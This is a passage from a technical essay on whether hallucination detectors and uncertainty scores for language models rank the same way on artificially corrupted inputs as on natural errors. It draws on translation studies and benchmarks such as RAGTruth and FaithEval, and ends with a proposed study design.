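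Some differences between errors matter little when comparing uncertainty scores. RAGTruth's annotators distinguished statements that conflict with the source from statements that have no basis in it. Agnimo and colleagues found that uncertainty scores ranked in nearly the same order on both kinds, although the best score was not always the same. A corruption test that leaves out some kinds of error therefore has the wrong mix only if those kinds affect the scores differently.

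### Evidence from machine translation

Machine translation researchers faced this problem earlier. Good translation systems seldom hallucinate, so researchers looked for ways to make them do it more often. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Lee, Firat and colleagues, 2019) and *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) both used an early method, perturbing the source sentence.

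*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) tested whether detectors rank in the same order on natural errors as on errors caused by a perturbation. The study used Meta's translation model NLLB-200 in 18 translation directions. Professional translators marked hallucinations (content unrelated to the source) and omissions (source content missing from the translation).

To induce errors, the researchers changed the model and not the source text. They took the layers that pass information from the source to the translation and multiplied their output by 0.3, so that the model would write fluent text that relied less on the source. Translators then annotated the results by the same rules.

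The table gives each detector's score, averaged over all translation directions. Among pairs of translations that differ in severity, the score is the share that the detector ranked correctly. This generalises AUROC to several levels of severity.

| Detector | What it uses | Hallucinations, natural | Hallucinations, induced | Omissions, natural | Omissions, induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | Probability of the translation | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
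| LaBSE | Similarity of source and translation | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| LASER | Similarity of source and translation | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| COMET-QE | Trained estimate of quality | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| ALTI | How much the translated words depend on the source | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| XNLI | Whether source and translation entail each other | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
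| ALTI-T | How much the model used each source word | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Attn-OT | How abnormal the attention pattern is | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Seq-Logprob, the only one of these based on the model's output probabilities, was the best detector of natural hallucinations but fell to fourth on induced ones. ALTI rose from fifth to first, probably because it measures the source's influence on the translation, which the perturbation weakened. For omissions, ALTI-T led on natural errors and XNLI on induced ones.

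ALTI was the best detector of induced hallucinations, but it scored 0.05 below the best detector on natural ones. XNLI was the best detector of induced omissions, but it scored 0.12 below the best on natural ones. Dale and colleagues conclude that results from perturbed translations are unlikely to transfer to natural translations.

Part of the disagreement came from the mix of errors. In a second comparison, the researchers reduced both sets so that both had the same number of each type of error from each text source and translation direction. Seq-Logprob and LaBSE then tied for first on natural hallucinations at 0.81. On induced ones, LaBSE and ALTI tied at 0.83 and Seq-Logprob scored 0.76. Among pairs of detectors whose scores differed on both sets, only Seq-Logprob and ALTI changed order.

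Dale and colleagues argue that conclusions fail to transfer even when the errors are matched. Their figures support this for omissions, where ALTI-T fell from 0.76 to 0.61 and XNLI rose from 0.59 to 0.67. For hallucinations, the matched figures support a weaker warning, because the ranking of detectors carried over almost entirely. The exception was a detector that measured what the perturbation had changed.

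The natural errors were not a random sample of errors in ordinary use either. The researchers added noisy online comments to their source texts. They chose only a minority of the translations at random and used several detectors to pick the rest. Six of those detectors are in the table, which could distort the comparison between them. Each translation direction had only 144 to 197 annotated translations, so small differences in rank may be due to chance.

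A detector that works on natural errors in one language pair may also fail in another. Dale and colleagues reproduced good results for the method behind Attn-OT on an existing German-English dataset, but across their own 18 translation directions, its detection of hallucinations was close to chance. XNLI did well on languages with plenty of training data but was almost at chance on the others.

The experiment differs from a corruption test in two ways. It gave an impaired model good source text, whereas a corruption test gives a normally working model bad evidence. People also labelled the translations in both sets, so the comparison isolates the origin of the errors. If a corruption test labels answers by their context instead, its results also reflect the gap between AUROC for detecting corrupted input and AUROC for detecting errors.

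### Uncertainty scores without corrupted contexts

Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks, none of which involved replacing or altering a passage. One task, RAGTruth, includes summaries, answers to questions about a passage, and descriptions of structured data. The other three come from HalluLens and supply no passage. PreciseWikiQA tests short facts from Wikipedia, LongWiki requires long answers, and NonExistentRefusal has questions about invented things, with an answer marked wrong if the model treats them as real.

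The table shows a selection of AUROCs, averaged over Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| AttentionScore | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| CocoaMSP | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
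| Mean token entropy | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Semantic density | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Eccentricity (contradiction) | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

RAGTruth is the only natural benchmark of the four and the only one with human labels. No uncertainty score had a higher average AUROC on it than counting the answer's tokens. AttentionScore, which is computed from the model's attention weights, matched the token count at 0.69. Perplexity and semantic entropy both scored below 0.5.

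The score based on maximum sequence probability rises with the length of an answer, whereas perplexity corrects for length. Since longer RAGTruth responses contain more hallucinations, this probably explains much of the difference between their AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.44. Length doesn't explain all of it, because within groups of similar length, maximum sequence probability still had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.75 for Mistral, though it was near or below chance for the Llama models.

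The scores ranked differently on PreciseWikiQA. Semantic density, which compares the meanings of sampled answers, reached an AUROC of 0.75, and eccentricity, which measures how much sampled answers contradict each other, reached 0.74. Both were below 0.5 on RAGTruth and NonExistentRefusal. Claim-conditioned probability, which checks whether other tokens the model might have written would have changed the meaning, was the steadiest of the strong scores, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.73. CocoaMSP, which combines the answer's probability with disagreement among samples, was nearly as steady.

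The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how well the rankings agreed. Tau is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The mean tau was only 0.09 to 0.13 for the same model on different tasks. If there are no ties, about 55% of pairs of scores keep their order from one task to another, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. For different models on the same task, tau was 0.71 on LongWiki, 0.66 on PreciseWikiQA, 0.34 on RAGTruth and 0.30 on NonExistentRefusal.

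A corruption test may rank scores differently from a natural benchmark, but judging by these figures, a test with no corrupted context may do so too. The translation results therefore don't show on their own that corruption tests are unusually misleading. Showing that would require comparing a corruption test's disagreement with the disagreement between ordinary tasks.

Poor scores were more consistent, with Mahalanobis distance among the five worst in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. It measures how far the model's internal representation of a case lies from those in a training set. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that it fails because a hallucinated response is still typical of the model's output and need not have an unusual representation.

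By contrast, a library question paired with a story about a bicycle may well have an unusual representation. Mahalanobis distance could therefore do very well in a corruption test while being useless on RAGTruth. Agnimo and colleagues did not run that test, but it would be an easy way to find out whether corrupted inputs favour scores that only respond to unfamiliar text.

The comparison is an imperfect guide to ordinary use. The three models are small and date from 2023, chosen because RAGTruth has annotated responses from them. They hallucinated in 57% to 67% of those responses and gave wrong answers to 86% to 93% of the PreciseWikiQA questions included in the analysis. A current model would make fewer errors, and perhaps different ones. A language model wrote the PreciseWikiQA questions, and questions about nonexistent things are deliberately designed to cause errors, just as swapped passages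 are.

### Scores that suit one kind of hallucination

Hajji and colleagues' results suggest why detector rankings change between tasks. They distinguish extrinsic hallucinations, which have no support in the training data, from intrinsic ones, which contradict the context or go beyond it. Semantic entropy was their best detector of extrinsic hallucinations but did poorly on intrinsic ones, where attention-based scores did best. They reason that a model gives varied answers when it lacks the relevant knowledge, but can give the same bad answer every time when it has a contradictory passage.

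RAUQ, the score on which they built, carries confidence forward from token to token. If $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ and $a_t$ is the attention that a selected part of the model pays to the previous token, the confidence at that point is

$$c_t=\alpha p_t+(1-\alpha)\,a_t\,c_{t-1},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, the previous confidence was 0.8 and the new token has a probability of 0.6. With attention of 0.5, the new confidence is 0.50, and with attention of 0.1, it is 0.34. RAUQ averages the negative logarithm of these values over the answer in each layer and takes the highest result. Its designers had observed that this attention tends to drop when an answer is going wrong.

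Hajji and colleagues replaced $a_t$ with attention to the input, reasoning that a model that ignores its context is more likely to go beyond it. On FaithEval's self-contradictory passages with Qwen2.5-7B, this raised RAUQ's AUROC only from 0.709 to 0.722. Perplexity and the entropy-based scores had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.51. The researchers chose $\alpha$ to maximise AUROC on the same benchmarks they used for the comparison, which favours RAUQ and its variants, though probably not by enough to explain a gap of 0.2.

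All three intrinsic datasets consist of constructed problems. Two, from FaithEval, have passages that contradict themselves or the facts, and the third has the unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0. The extrinsic datasets, PreciseWikiQA and a set of questions about invented things, supply no passage. Comparing intrinsic with extrinsic hallucinations therefore also compares defective passages with no passage. This comparison can't show whether semantic entropy fails on intrinsic hallucinations in general or only on those caused by a defective passage.

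The labels also differ from those in other tests with false passages. FaithEval's counterfactual set counts an answer as correct if it matches the passage, even when the passage is false.

RAGTruth can be used to check this, because its hallucinations are intrinsic but occur with ordinary source texts. Semantic entropy's poor performance carried over to RAGTruth, where its average AUROC was 0.42 in the comparison by Agnimo and colleagues. But RAUQ had an average AUROC of only 0.44 on RAGTruth, far below its 0.709 on the self-contradictory passages.

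This contrast is a reason for caution in choosing a detector from constructed contexts, but the two studies differ in other ways. They used different models, and RAGTruth responses are much longer than the answers to FaithEval questions. Agnimo and colleagues also left $\alpha$ at 0.5 and didn't test the version of RAUQ that uses attention to the input.

### The case for transfer

The strongest practical argument for artificial cases is that natural errors are scarce. If a model hallucinates in 3% of its answers, an experimenter must check about 8,300 answers to find 250 hallucinations, while a corruption test can produce 250 corrupted cases in an afternoon. Dale and colleagues had to search for likely errors even with a translation model much weaker than today's systems. A benchmark with only 20 natural errors is too small to rank detectors reliably.

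Some detectors developed with artificial errors have also performed well on genuine ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) reports finding all 20 genuine errors in a test, with false alarms on 22.1% of the error-free cases. With only 20 errors, however, the true detection rate could be as low as 83% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). *HalluGen* (2025), which concerns hallucinations in images, reports AUCs of 0.91 and 0.77 on synthetic images and 0.73 on real ones, which is still well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

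Both results concern detecting errors, whereas the usual corruption test counts corrupted inputs as positives even when the answer is right. The success of *HalluGen* is therefore weak evidence about whether a reader model's uncertainty will transfer to hallucinations in ordinary use.

Researchers can also induce uncertainty artificially to train a model or a detector. Artificial cases don't need to be as realistic for training as they do for testing, because training on unrealistic examples can still help, and researchers can check whether it did on a separate set of genuine errors. When the final result comes from corrupted contexts, the experiment has no way to show that those contexts were unrepresentative.

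The argument from scarcity is most convincing for screening. If a score doesn't change when the evidence disappears and the model begins to guess, an experimenter has a reason to doubt it before paying for annotation. But even screening could reject a useful score, such as base-model entropy for Gemma on TriviaQA, which ranked mistakes well but barely detected corrupted passages.

### A study that would settle the matter

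A direct test of the fourth premise would apply the same scores to the same models on both corrupted and natural cases. For a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, it could work as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of real questions, along with the passages that the search system returned and the answers that the model gave. Don't use any of the competing scores to choose cases.
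2. Have people label each answer as right, wrong or abstained, and as supported or unsupported. They should also record whether the passages contained the answer, lacked it or supported a wrong one.
3. Make corrupted versions of the same questions with random passages, related passages without the answer and doctored passages. Let the same models answer them with the same instructions, and label those answers in the same way.
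4. Compute every score for every answer, and repeat the study with several reader models and more than one task.

This design gives three AUROCs for each score. The first measures how well the score separates corrupted inputs from intact ones. The second measures how well it separates wrong answers from right ones among the corrupted cases, and the third does the same for the natural cases. If the scores rank differently on the first two AUROCs, the difference comes from the labels. If they rank differently on the last two, the artificial contexts have produced different errors or right answers from those in the natural cases.

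The experimenter could then match the two collections by type of error, as Dale and colleagues did. If matching restored the ranking found on natural errors, the experimenter could make a corruption test useful by adjusting its mix of cases. If the rankings still differed, errors caused by corrupted contexts would differ from natural errors of the same type in some way that affects the scores.

The agreement between the corrupted and natural rankings should be judged against the agreement between two random halves of the natural data, which won't be perfect either. If Kendall's tau between the halves is 0.8, a tau of 0.7 between corrupted and natural cases would make the corruption test almost as good as more natural data for ranking scores, while a tau of 0.1 would make it nearly worthless for that purpose. The experimenter should also report how much AUROC on natural errors is lost by choosing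 the score that does best on the corruption test. Two nearly equal scores can swap places without much harm, but a loss of 0.12, as with omissions in translation, would matter to anyone using the detector.

Labelling would be the main expense. To reduce it, the experimenter could check a larger share of the answers that seem likely to be wrong, as long as every answer has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Weighting each selected answer by the inverse of its chance would recover the mix of errors in ordinary use. If the experimenter checked only the answers that a few detectors rated most likely to be wrong, the sample would leave out errors that all of those detectors miss, so weighting could not recover that mix.
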